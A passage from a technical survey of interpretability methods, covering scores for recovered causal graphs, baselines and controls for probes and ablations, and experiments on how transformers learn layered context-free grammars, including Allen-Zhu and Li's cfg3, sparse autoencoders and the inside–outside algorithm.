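$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{\text{pa}} p(y \mid x, \text{pa})\,p(\text{pa}).$$

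The SID counts the ordered pairs (X, Y) for which the recovered graph can give the wrong effect of X on Y. With four variables there are 12 pairs, and the recovered graph is wrong on 4 of them: the effects of B on C and D, and those of C on B and D. For example, C is a cause of B in the recovered graph, which implies that setting B would not change C.

Two smaller mistakes show how far these scores can diverge.

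| Graph compared with the truth | Directed F1 | Undirected F1 | SHD | SHD between classes | SID (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recovered graph | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Only A → B reversed | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Only B → C reversed | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Reversing A → B gives a graph that is Markov equivalent to the true graph, because B and D still collide at C and no new collider appears. Reversing B → C removes that collider and creates another at B, so observational data can rule this graph out. SHD and F1 give both mistakes the same score.

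If the method had only observational data, the fair target is the equivalence class. Researchers draw the class as a single graph in which a link has an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every member, then compute the SHD between two such graphs. In the graph for the true graph's class, the A–B and A–D links have no arrowheads, while both links into C keep theirs. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) computes both SHD and F1 this way because a method could otherwise lose points for choosing the wrong member of the right class.

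The equivalent graph has the worst score in the SID column because Markov equivalent graphs can imply different effects of interventions. Peters and Bühlmann suggest reporting the lowest and highest SID over the equivalence class, which here would be 0 and 5. If the training data included marked interventions that determined the direction of every edge, the exact graph would be the right target and the score of 5 would indicate a real failure.

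Scoring by class can still exaggerate errors. The single wrong arrow between B and C became three differences between the classes. Taeb, Guo and Henckel (2025) argue in *Model-oriented graph distances via partially ordered sets* that SHD tends to exaggerate distances between classes because it counts each edge separately, even when no valid class lies in between. In their example, SHD placed one graph much closer to the truth than another, but the closer graph by SHD fitted simulated data worse.

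The weights are also a matter of convention. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds 1 for an extra arrow, 1/3 for a reversed one and 1/4 for a missing one, on the grounds that false arrows do more harm. With its full set of weights for classes, the recovered graph above would score 0.95 instead of 3. By contrast, Peters and Bühlmann prove that SID is zero whenever the recovered graph contains every true arrow, however many extra arrows it has, so a method could get a perfect SID by linking every pair of variables in the right order.

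Many methods give each possible arrow a score instead of a yes or no. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow outranks a randomly chosen absent one, with 0.5 for guessing. It doesn't require a threshold, but in a sparse graph it can make a poor ranking look very good. For example, a graph with 100 variables has 9,900 possible arrows. If 100 of them are true, a method that ranks 100 false arrows first and all the true ones next has an AUROC of 0.99, although its top 100 arrows are all wrong. *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018) uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be much lower in this case.

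High recall alone can mislead in the same way. In *Causal Local States*, Braun, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) recovered every true parent in a simulated system of 40 variables, for a recall of 1.000. But they kept an average of 8.25 parents per variable where the equations have three, so precision was only about 0.36. The forecasts were still as good as those of a model given the true graph, so whether the result counts as a success depends on whether the goal was to forecast or to recover the graph.

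### What to compare a probe with

Suppose a probe predicts the number of letter pairs around the c in mirror strings. Forty percent of the strings have no pairs, so a probe that always predicts zero is right 40 percent of the time without using any information from the model. Any useful probe must beat this majority-class rate, which is higher when the variable's values are less evenly distributed.

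An untrained network is a stricter baseline, because its random weights still pass on information about the tokens and their positions, which may be enough for a probe to work out the answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) is named after a 2009 study that found apparently significant brain activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar problem with probes. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but a significance test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

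The test compares the trained network's score $T$ with the scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$ from $B$ random networks:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. A trained network can fail this test even when the information is present. Much of what a probe needs to identify parts of speech is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers, so the difference in score between the trained and random networks measures what training added. The result also depends on which parts of the network are randomised. For a probe that predicted the locations of places from their names, the paper kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance, and the trained layers improved on that only slightly.

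Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe can memorise. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict those tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 percent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra tenth of a point on real tags could easily have come from memorisation. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

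Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the standard check in 2026, but others have criticized it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which made it look unselective even though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels. A vector that makes the word easy to identify also makes a random tag easy to learn, so a high control score may reflect the representation instead of the probe.

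The original control task works poorly for planted grammars. The mirror language has only three tokens, and even a weak probe can memorise a random label for each. A control has to scramble whatever the probe could exploit instead, which is often position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls of this kind. One gives every state at a given position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The second would be useless for counting the pairs in mirror strings, because the position of the c determines the number of pairs. Every c at a given position has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing. The probe would need to target something that position does not determine, such as which letter comes just before the c.

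*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the control in a ratio instead of subtracting it. Its score is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to the control's error. Applied to Hewitt and Liang's figures, this gives 0.90 for the linear probe and 0.63 for the one with a hidden layer. The linear probe still scores higher, but the gap is proportionally much smaller than with subtraction, which gives 26.0 and 4.5.

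### Measuring whether the model uses the structure

An ablation score also needs a control, because removing almost anything may damage a network. Suppose that removing five chosen attention heads lowers accuracy from 95 to 60 percent, and removing five random heads from the same layers lowers it to 85 percent on average. Only 25 of the 35 points lost are specific to the chosen heads. When the ablation removes a direction from the residual stream, the control removes a random direction instead, ideally one along which the activations vary about as much.

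A small loss after an ablation is harder to interpret. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two internal values, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so both would appear idle in single ablations. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that A is connected to it.

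For activation patching, the usual score is the share of the gap between two runs that the patch closes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Say a model gives b a probability of 0.99 after "abc" and 0.01 after "aac". Patching one activation from the first run into the second raises the probability to 0.70. Recovery is then 70 percent. If the researcher measures log-odds instead of probabilities, the same patch recovers 59 percent.

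Interchange intervention accuracy is stricter than ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that answers all four of its possible inputs correctly but scores only 81.25 percent, because 6 of 32 swaps give a different output from the causal model. But a network can score 50 percent even if the swapped activation does nothing. Suppose a researcher swaps the activation for the second letter between random mirror strings that begin with at least two letters. Half the time, both strings have the same second letter, so the hypothesis correctly predicts no change. The definition in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* averages over every combination of inputs, including those where the swap should change nothing, so accuracy on swaps that should change the output should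 be reported separately.

### Comparing experiments

A score of 0.5 on one testbed can be a better result than 0.75 on another. In the four-variable graph, guessing four of the 12 possible arrows at random gives an expected F1 of about 0.33. With 100 variables and 100 arrows, guessing 100 arrows at random gives about 0.01. KL divergence also depends on the grammar. Schulz and colleagues consider a grammar in which S becomes x with probability $p$ and otherwise becomes two new copies of S. If the model handles S equally well in every context, the divergence is proportional to $1/(2p-1)$. Lowering $p$ from 0.75 to 0.55 multiplies the divergence by five, even though the model is no worse at any single step.

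Other differences have no common unit. Probes train on the true labels, while other methods may use none. Automata have their own test, which checks whether a model treats histories alike when they lead to the same state. For time series, the choice of which edges to count as true can reverse a ranking. Giving several scores helps, and *On the Role of Sparsity and DAG Constraints for Learning Linear DAGs* (2020) reports SHD, SHD between classes, SID and recall. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls for reports to also include the result on a suitable random network, the variation across training runs and choices of analysis, the alternatives that the evidence leaves open, and whether the claim is about prediction or mechanism.

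A useful report on the graph above might read as follows. The method used only observational data and a threshold set without looking at the true graph, and it found two of four arrows and three of four links. The recovered graph had an SHD of 3 with reversals counted once, compared with 4 for an empty graph, and the distance between equivalence classes was also 3. The recovered graph could be wrong about 4 of 12 interventions. The report would also include how much these figures varied between training runs, what the same method found in an untrained network, and whether changing the recovered links inside the model changed its predictions.

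## Layered context-free grammars in GPT-2-sized models

In a mirror string, every letter after the c has exactly one possible partner, so parsing is easy. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted grammars that are harder to parse, so they invented a family called cfg3. They trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small, with 86 million parameters, on strings from one grammar at a time. They consider English grammars too easy. A grammar based on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-parsed sentences, produces strings that average 28 tokens, and a network with only 135,000 parameters learned to generate valid ones about 95 percent of the time.

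### The cfg3 grammars

A cfg3 tree has seven levels. Level 1 is the root and level 7 holds the tokens, which in the hard grammars are 1, 2 and 3. Each level in between has three nonterminals of its own. Every rule rewrites a symbol into two or three symbols of the next level, and all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. A string therefore has between 2⁶ = 64 and 3⁶ = 729 tokens. In cfg3f, the hardest grammar, each nonterminal has three or four rules and the median string has 247 tokens.

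This is the start of one derivation in cfg3f. The first five steps each expand the leftmost symbol, and the last expands all three symbols under the first 10:

- root → 20 21
- 20 → 16 17
- 16 → 15 15
- 15 → 10 10
- 10 → 8 9 9
- 8 → 1 2, 9 → 3 3, 9 → 1 1

The string begins 1 2 3 3 1 1. These tokens alone don't determine where the spans end, because cfg3f also has the rule 8 → 3 3 1. The third, fourth and fifth tokens could be a complete 8, and the sixth could begin another span. Resolving this may require tokens much further along, and the same ambiguity occurs at every higher level.

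The textbook solution is dynamic programming, which solves small subproblems, stores the answers and combines them. Let DP(i, j, a) be true if symbol a can produce the tokens from position i + 1 to position j. In the example, DP(0, 2, 8), DP(2, 4, 9) and DP(4, 6, 9) are all true, so the rule 10 → 8 9 9 makes DP(0, 6, 10) true. DP(2, 5, 8) is also true, although that 8 is not in the tree. The algorithm has to keep such candidates until it can use a longer span to rule them out, and its running time can grow with the cube of the string's length. Once the whole string is available, there is almost always only one tree, so the experimenter has a definite label for every token.

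### What the models could generate

Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model for 100,000 steps on 4.9 billion tokens, sampling new strings throughout, so a test string was very unlikely to have appeared in training. To test a model, they gave it either nothing or the first 50 tokens of a new string, let it write the rest, and checked the result with a parser.

The models differed in how they encoded position. The plain model used GPT-2's original scheme, which gives each absolute position its own vector. A second used relative positions, making attention depend directly on the distance between tokens, and a third used rotary embeddings, which achieve something similar by rotating vectors according to position. The relative and rotary models completed most strings correctly on every grammar, while the plain model did noticeably worse on the two hardest. On cfg3f, its KL divergence from the true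 next-token probabilities was about ten times that of the relative model. One likely reason is that the training windows cut the text at random places, so a token's absolute position in the window is a poor guide to its place in its string.

Memorising a small set of strings could not explain these results. The true distribution of cfg3f has an entropy of about 268 bits, which implies more than 10⁸⁰ possible strings, and the models' entropies were between 269 and 275 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li also used a birthday-paradox argument. If 20,000 samples contain no repeats, the number of possibilities is probably at least on the order of 20,000², or 400 million, which is more than the number of parameters in the model. They found this much variety even among the expansions of a single nonterminal over four levels.

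Two models with restricted attention came closer to the true distribution of cfg3f than the plain model did. In the first, the attention weights were trainable but depended only on the distance between tokens. In the second, the weights were fixed, and each of the eight heads averaged over a set number of previous tokens, from 1 for the first head to 255 for the last. In the abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Allen-Zhu and Li call uniform attention alone "surprisingly effective".

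When Allen-Zhu and Li randomised some of the tokens in a prefix, models trained on clean strings produced a valid continuation of the original prefix only about 30 percent of the time. When sampling favoured the most probable tokens, putting errors into a tenth of the training strings raised this to between 60 and 82 percent, depending on the kind of error. Clean strings do not show what should follow an ungrammatical prefix, so the 30 percent figure is weak evidence against a learned parser.

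The grammars are also near the limit of what these models can learn. In a 2025 follow-up to Allen-Zhu and Li, Allen-Zhu added one more level to create cfg3k, a grammar with strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. Models of the same size struggled with it, even with extra layers that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Allen-Zhu interprets such failures as slow learning on a fixed training budget. It is unclear whether longer training would succeed.

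### Reading nonterminals with a position-weighted probe

An ordinary probe reads the activations at one position. That can't work for every token here, because at the first token of a span a left-to-right model has not yet seen the rest of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's probe therefore combines the last layer's vectors from the whole string. To predict the ancestors of token i, it computes

$$G_i(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{H}\sum_{k} w_{r,i\to k}\; f_r\big(E_k(x)\big), \qquad w_{r,i\to k}=\frac{\exp\langle P_{i,r},P_{k,r}\rangle}{\sum_{k'}\exp\langle P_{i,r},P_{k',r}\rangle}.$$

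Here $E_k(x)$ is the vector at position k, and each $f_r$ is a linear map that turns it into one score per nonterminal. The weights $w$ determine how much position k contributes to the prediction for position i. They are computed from trained vectors $P$ that depend only on position, so although they resemble attention weights, the prediction is still linear in the activations. With H = 16 heads, the probe has far fewer parameters than a separate linear map from the whole string to each token.

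The table gives the results for cfg3f. Each entry under a level is the percentage of tokens for which the probe predicted the correct ancestor at that level. Level 6 is just above the tokens, and level 2 is just below the root.

| Model | KL per token | Level 6 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00455 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| Relative positions | 0.00043 | 100 | 97.5 | 94.8 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
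| Rotary positions | 0.00060 | 100 | 97.7 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Attention by distance only | 0.00093 | 100 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Fixed uniform attention | 0.00112 | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| Untrained | – | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

Near the root, the untrained network scored 69 percent. Training raised this by about 17 points for the plain model and about 26 for the model with rotary positions. At level 4, training added about 50 points for both. The untrained score near the root is probably high because position is a good clue there. Three of the four root rules begin with a 20, so guessing 20 for an early token is usually right.

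Allen-Zhu and Li also probed DeBERTa, which learns by filling in masked tokens using the text on both sides. It scored at least as well as the plain model at levels 4 to 6, but its score fell to 77.5 percent just below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model can fill most gaps from the nearest 20 or so tokens, without working out the top of the tree.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran each configuration only once, so half-point differences between trained models mean little. The trained models' margin over the untrained network is much too large to be explained by variation between runs.

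### Where the nonterminals are stored

The full probe uses tokens on both sides of i, so its success doesn't show what information is available when the model has to predict the next token. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore restricted the probe to the vector at i, or to i and its two neighbours, and tested it only on tokens that end a span, where a left-to-right model has first seen the whole span. The restricted probe still predicted the span's nonterminal accurately. In the example, the vector at the sixth token should encode both the 9 that covers tokens five and six and the 10 that covers all six.

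This test assumes the span ends are already known, so Allen-Zhu and Li trained another probe to find them. At level 5 of cfg3f, the full version of this probe was right for 98.3 percent of tokens in the plain model and 85.6 percent in an untrained one. Just below the root, the figures were nearly equal, at 99.7 and 99.4 percent. Only two or three tokens in a string end a span at that level, so a probe that always answered "no" would score about 99 percent.

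### From attention patterns to a parsing algorithm

If the model stores nonterminals at span ends, it has to bring them together to parse anything larger. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of this in the attention weights. Most of the variation in these weights comes from distance, with some heads concentrating on nearby tokens and others reaching further back. Distance alone could therefore make it look as if the model linked neighbouring spans, since neighbours are close together. To remove this effect, they computed the average weight for each layer l, head h and distance, and subtracted it:

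$$B_{l,h,j\to i}(x)=A_{l,h,j\to i}(x)-\overline{A}_{l,h,j-i}.$$

$A_{l,h,j\to i}$ is the weight that position j gives to the earlier position i. A positive B means that j attends to i more than usual for two tokens that far apart. B was highest when i was the end of a span, and it fell sharply just one token to either side. It was higher still when j also ended a span, and among such pairs it was highest for the nearest ends. Different layers specialised in different levels of the tree.

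Allen-Zhu and Li match this pattern to the recurrence behind dynamic programming. For a rule a → b c, it is

$$\mathrm{DP}(k,i,b)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{DP}(i,j,c)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{DP}(k,j,a).$$

Suppose the second 10 in the example also covers six tokens. To establish that the first twelve tokens form a 15, the model must combine DP(0, 6, 10) with DP(6, 12, 10). According to the probe results, the model stores the first around position 6 and the second around position 12. Position 12 must therefore read from position 6. These positions are neighbouring ends of the same level, which is the kind of pair that receives extra attention.

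Generating text requires a second recurrence for DP₂(j, a), which is true if symbol a can follow the first j tokens. Given a rule b → c a, if b could start after position i and the tokens from i + 1 to j form a c, then a can follow position j. This again requires information from position i to reach position j, but i is now the nearest span end at a different level. Those links also received extra attention. To match the grammar's frequencies, the model would have to track probabilities instead of true-or-false values, as the inside–outside algorithm does.

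### Is it dynamic programming?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the models "largely mimic dynamic programming". The match is good, but all the evidence is correlational because they ran no interchange interventions. A researcher could, for example, replace the vector at position 6 with one from a string whose first six tokens form an 11, and see whether the model now predicts what can follow an 11.

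It is also unclear what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the same dynamic program can be implemented in exponentially many ways, because it can visit subproblems in any order and split three-symbol rules differently. They say that identifying the implementation a transformer uses is nearly impossible, so they look for what all implementations share, which is stored results for the true tree and a way to combine neighbours. But a different algorithm could also have these features, since any accurate left-to-right parser would benefit from keeping a record of finished spans and consulting it.

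The two models with restricted attention are the hardest results to reconcile with Allen-Zhu and Li's account. In the model with fixed uniform attention, position 12 cannot attend selectively to position 6. It always receives eight averages over the same sets of positions, whatever the string contains. Yet probes recovered this model's nonterminals about as well as the rotary model's, and better than those of the plain model, whose attention could follow the tree. So accurate probes do not require boundary-based attention. The restricted models may still do something like dynamic programming if their MLP layers extract the needed information from the averages, but then the attention patterns in the ordinary models are weaker evidence than they seem. In favour of the account, the relative and rotary models matched the true probabilities better, with roughly half the KL divergence of the model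 with fixed attention. Attention that responds to content seems to help, though the gain doesn't show what the models use it for.

*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a transformer can at least contain such a program. It constructs one by hand for grammars with a fixed number of levels. In each layer, attention heads gather the children of a span. An MLP then compares them with a stored list of rules and writes the parent's symbol into the residual stream, where the next layer can use it. Neurons represent the values DP(k, j, a). After these layers, further MLP layers compute which tokens may come next. The number of layers grows in proportion to the number of levels, even though the strings can grow exponentially longer.

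The theorem requires all the rules for a given nonterminal to have the same length, so it does not cover cfg3f, whose root can expand into either two or three symbols. The construction also needs a separate attention head in every layer for each possible tree shape. A seven-level tree whose nodes each have two or three children has about 10⁸⁸ possible shapes, so no trained network could use this method on cfg3. The guarantee is also fairly weak, since the network must give almost no probability to impossible tokens but may get the frequencies of the possible ones wrong.

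The heads in this construction depend only on position, as in one of Allen-Zhu and Li's handicapped models. Nandakumar and colleagues present their result as support for the dynamic-programming interpretation. It shows that the computation is possible, but also that a transformer can parse without attention that responds to content, and such attention was half of the evidence for that interpretation. They leave open how ordinary training produces the much more compressed representations in real models.

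### The rules themselves

The probes achieve latent-variable recovery on a much harder grammar than the mirror strings, but Allen-Zhu and Li did not achieve rule recovery, which would mean extracting the list of planted rules from a model. They know that 10 → 8 9 9 is a rule because they wrote it, and their probes learned the names 8, 9 and 10 from labels. The hand-built network of Nandakumar and colleagues stores its rules as a look-up table in the MLP layers, so those layers are a natural place to search. Allen-Zhu and Li's analysis covers only the hidden states, attention and token embeddings.

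The strings may not determine the rules. Clark and Fijalkow's guarantee requires each nonterminal to have a word that only it can produce, but in cfg3f the nonterminals 7, 8 and 9 can each produce all three tokens. The probes found the planted nonterminals so reliably that training seems to favour something close to them. This may also reflect the choice of grammar, since Allen-Zhu and Li picked layered grammars with a "canonical representation" to get clean results. The probes also worked on another family, cfg9, whose trees have branches of unequal depth. Allen-Zhu and Li did not run probes on two further families because a string could have several trees and so no unique labels.

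One experiment comes closer to exposing part of a grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the three tokens a bag of words and replaced every occurrence of a token with a random word from its bag. With 90 words and overlapping bags, the plain model's completions were valid 70 to 75 percent of the time, compared with at least 91.9 percent for the relative model. The trained word embeddings fell into groups that matched the bags. A researcher who did not know the bags could probably have found them by clustering the embeddings, which would recover the bottom layer of rules without labels, but not the nesting.

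### Searching without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to find hidden variables that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network trained to reproduce an activation vector x:

$$\hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The middle layer usually has more units, called latents, than x has entries, but only some of them can be active at once. Researchers hope each latent will represent one meaningful variable.

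Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested this hope on two-layer transformers trained on simple PCFGs. The three languages were balanced brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a small fragment of English. The transformers produced valid strings more than 99 percent of the time. The SAEs took the first layer's output as input.

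In the arithmetic language, a generator must track how many more expressions it needs. The count starts at 1, an operator with n arguments raises it by n − 1, and a digit lowers it by 1. After a two-argument operator and one digit, it is back at 1. Menon and colleagues found a latent that was active almost exactly when the count was 1, with a correlation of 0.972. The count is a real hidden variable because it depends on everything earlier in the string. In the English model, they found latents for adjectives and adverbs, with correlations of 0.985 and 0.999. These are less impressive because each part of speech has its own ten words, and a latent could just respond to those. They list no latents for noun phrases or verb phrases, the nonterminals that produce the nesting.

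The results depended heavily on the SAE's settings. Menon and colleagues measured how often a transformer still wrote valid strings when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. When they limited the number of active latents directly and used no normalisation, the average was 99.9 percent for arithmetic, 92.5 percent for English and 49.3 percent for brackets. Normalising the inputs and reconstructions brought all three below 1 percent. Penalising the size of the latents, another common way to encourage sparsity, gave poor reconstructions in nearly every case. Even the successful English latents came from an SAE that allowed up to 128 active latents for a vector with 128 entries, which is not very sparse.

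Menon and colleagues then fixed individual latents at chosen values while the transformer was generating text. With the arithmetic latent set to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum, the model still wrote exactly as many expressions as each prompt needed (one, two, four or eight). Fixing the adjective latent had no visible effect on the mix of words or on how often the sentences were grammatical. They conclude that the latents are only correlated with the variables. That may be right, but they fixed only one latent at a time, and the transformer's second layer could recover the count from other latents or from earlier tokens.

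To get latents that affect the output, Menon and colleagues added a term to the SAE's training loss. It mixes the latents of two tokens from the same string and penalises the SAE unless the model's outputs mix in the same proportions. This partly worked for English. Raising the adjective latent now made nouns more common, as it should, because only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar. But the sentences became much less grammatical as soon as the mix of words shifted noticeably. In the bracket and arithmetic models, the researchers found nothing with the new term. They explain that it rewards latents with a nearly linear effect on the output. This suits words whose successors don't depend on context, but not nested structure, where what comes next does depend on context.

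The SAE was trained without labels, but people inspected its latents by hand and looked for a counter, bracket depth and parts of speech because they knew the grammars required these. Someone who didn't know the grammar would have had to work out that a latent meant "exactly one more expression needed" from examples of when it was active.

Later work suggests that the choice of SAE also limits which concepts can be found. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that each type of SAE rests on its own assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. A latent in a standard ReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a network stored bracket depth as a distance along a line, a single latent could pick out depths of 11 or more, as one of Menon and colleagues' bracket latents did, but not a depth of exactly 5. Autoencoders that fix the number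 of active latents rest on the assumption that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new type without these two restrictions, and it found concepts that the others missed. They recommend matching the autoencoder to the arrangement of the concepts, which is hard to do without already knowing what the concepts are.

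## Ambiguous grammars and the emergence of parsing during training

Allen-Zhu and Li probed their cfg3 models only after training, so their results don't show how the models learned to store nonterminals. Later experiments track this learning during training, using grammars in which short stretches of text are often ambiguous. They compare the models with the inside–outside algorithm, a probabilistic form of dynamic programming that Baker published in 1979.

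### Inside–outside on a five-token string

Take a small grammar in which P produces a pair of tokens and T produces a triple. Each symbol has two rules, and each rule has probability ½:

- S → P T, or S → T P
- P → a b, or P → b d
- T → a b c, or T → b d a

Suppose a model has seen "abab" and must predict the fifth and last token. The inside pass works upwards from the tokens. For every symbol Z and every span from token i to token j, it computes α(Z, i, j), the probability that Z would produce exactly those tokens. For rules with two children,

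$$\alpha(Z,i,j)=\sum_{U,V}\sum_{k} p(Z\to U\,V)\;\alpha(U,i,k)\;\alpha(V,k+1,j).$$

When the last token is unspecified, the inside pass finds four candidate spans below the root: a P over tokens 1–2, a P over 3–4, a T over 3–5 if the last token is c, and a P over 4–5 if it is d.

Two of these candidates cannot be part of a complete tree. A P over tokens 3–4 would leave the last token on its own, which is impossible because no symbol produces a single token. A P over tokens 4–5 would need a T over tokens 1–3, and T cannot produce "aba". The outside pass removes both by working down from the root and computing β(Z, i, j), the probability of producing everything outside the span with Z in the span's place. For the T over tokens 3–5, β is p(S → P T) × α(P, 1, 2) = ½ × ½ = ¼. For the P over tokens 4–5, it is ½ × α(T, 1, 3) = 0. The last token must therefore be c.

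After "bdab", the next token could be c or d, because the first three tokens now form a valid T. The inside–outside algorithm gives each a probability of ½. A model that looked only at the last two tokens, "ab", would give c ⅔ and d ⅓ after both prefixes. Its average loss over such strings would be 0.64 nats, compared with 0.46 for inside–outside. We can therefore tell from the loss alone whether a model uses the earlier tokens.

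### Probes on masked-word models

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* that the inside–outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss for predicting masked words in text generated by a PCFG. Training to minimise this loss could therefore favour the algorithm, though any other computation with the same outputs would have the same loss.

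Zhao and colleagues also built a transformer by hand that runs the algorithm, with about two layers per word and one attention head per nonterminal. For a grammar of English with 1,600 nonterminals and sentences of 25 words, that means about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each, while BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. They cut the number of heads per layer to 15 by keeping only the most common nonterminals and compressing them, which lowered the F1 of the resulting trees on real English from 78.8 to 71.3. The compressed version still needs about two layers per word, so a 25-word sentence requires far more layers than BERT has.

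RoBERTa-style models were trained on sentences sampled from the English grammar. These sentences have syntax but no meaning, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the tree. On the 12-layer model, a linear probe recovered trees with an F1 of 71.3, compared with 81.6 for the inside–outside algorithm using the true grammar and less than 41 for probes on the word embeddings. Another probe used the vectors at the two ends of a span to predict the span's probability as computed by inside–outside. When this probe had one hidden layer, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for two-word spans and 0.77 for ten-word spans.

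These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a one-layer model did nearly as well. It reached an F1 of 63.2 using the linear probe and correlations of 0.88 and 0.68 using the nonlinear probe. The hand-built version of the algorithm needs far more than one layer, so most of the probes' success must come from something simpler.

### Random grammars with adjustable ambiguity

English grammars are too irregular to calculate analytically what a partly trained model should be able to predict. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) uses random grammars instead. Its varying-tree random hierarchy model has L levels of rules and v symbols at each level. Every symbol has fv rules with two children and fv² rules with three. The children are drawn at random from the level below, and no two rules use the same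 pair or triple, so each pair or triple has at most one possible parent. With v = 8 and f = ¼, every symbol has 2 two-child rules and 16 three-child rules. Across all 8 symbols, these rules use 16 of the 64 possible pairs and 128 of the 512 possible triples.

The parameter f is the share of combinations that are grammatical, and it also determines how ambiguous the grammar is. If abc is a valid triple, ab is also a valid pair with probability f. When it is, the three tokens alone aren't enough to determine where the span ends. For f up to about ⅜, the rest of the sentence almost always determines the shape of the tree. At higher values, some sentences have several possible trees even when read as a whole.

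A learner can discover such rules from local correlations. Two pairs with the same parent are interchangeable, because nothing else in the sentence depends on which of them the parent produced. They must therefore have the same pattern of correlation with the symbol at the root. Parley and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for a learner that sees sentences together with their root symbols:

1. Measure how each adjacent pair of tokens correlates with the root.
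2. Discard the pairs with weak correlations, which are mostly accidental neighbours.
3. Group the remaining pairs by their pattern of correlations, and treat each group as the children of one parent.
4. Assign triples to the same parents, after subtracting the correlations that come from pairs inside them.
5. Fill in the inferred parents and repeat one level up.

For large vocabularies, they prove that this finds all the rules, up to the names of the symbols. It is rule recovery from the data, not from a network. If $p_2$ is the probability of a two-child rule, and $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-child and three-child rules per symbol, the number of sentences needed grows as

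$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{\,L-1}.$$

With L = 3, v = 8, f = ¼ and $p_2$ = ½, this is 32,768 times an unknown constant, for a grammar that can produce more than 10¹⁶ sentences.

Parley and colleagues then trained convolutional networks and transformers to predict the root. The number of sentences the networks needed grew with vocabulary size, as the formula predicts. This supports their conjecture that the networks also learn by grouping, but Parley and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check. The result also depends on the rules being random. In earlier work they cite, rules chosen to cancel the useful correlations made learning practically impossible.

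### Loss plateaus worked out from the grammar

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) removed the root labels. The models were GPT-2-style transformers, mostly with 6 or 12 layers, trained to predict the last token of a sentence from all the tokens before it. With L = 3, v = 8 and f = ¼, sentences have 8 to 27 tokens and 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley tested the models only on 27-token sentences, in which every symbol has three children. These sentences are the hardest to learn and make up about 1 in 8,000 training sentences.

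The test loss fell in steps, with long plateaus between them, and Parley could calculate the height of each plateau from the grammar alone. Suppose a model uses only the last two visible tokens but knows that the final three tokens form a triple. On average, vf = 2 tokens could complete the triple, so the loss is about

$$\ln(vf) \approx 0.69.$$

A model that doesn't know this must also allow for a final pair, as in the "abab" example. That nearly doubles the number of candidates and raises the loss to about

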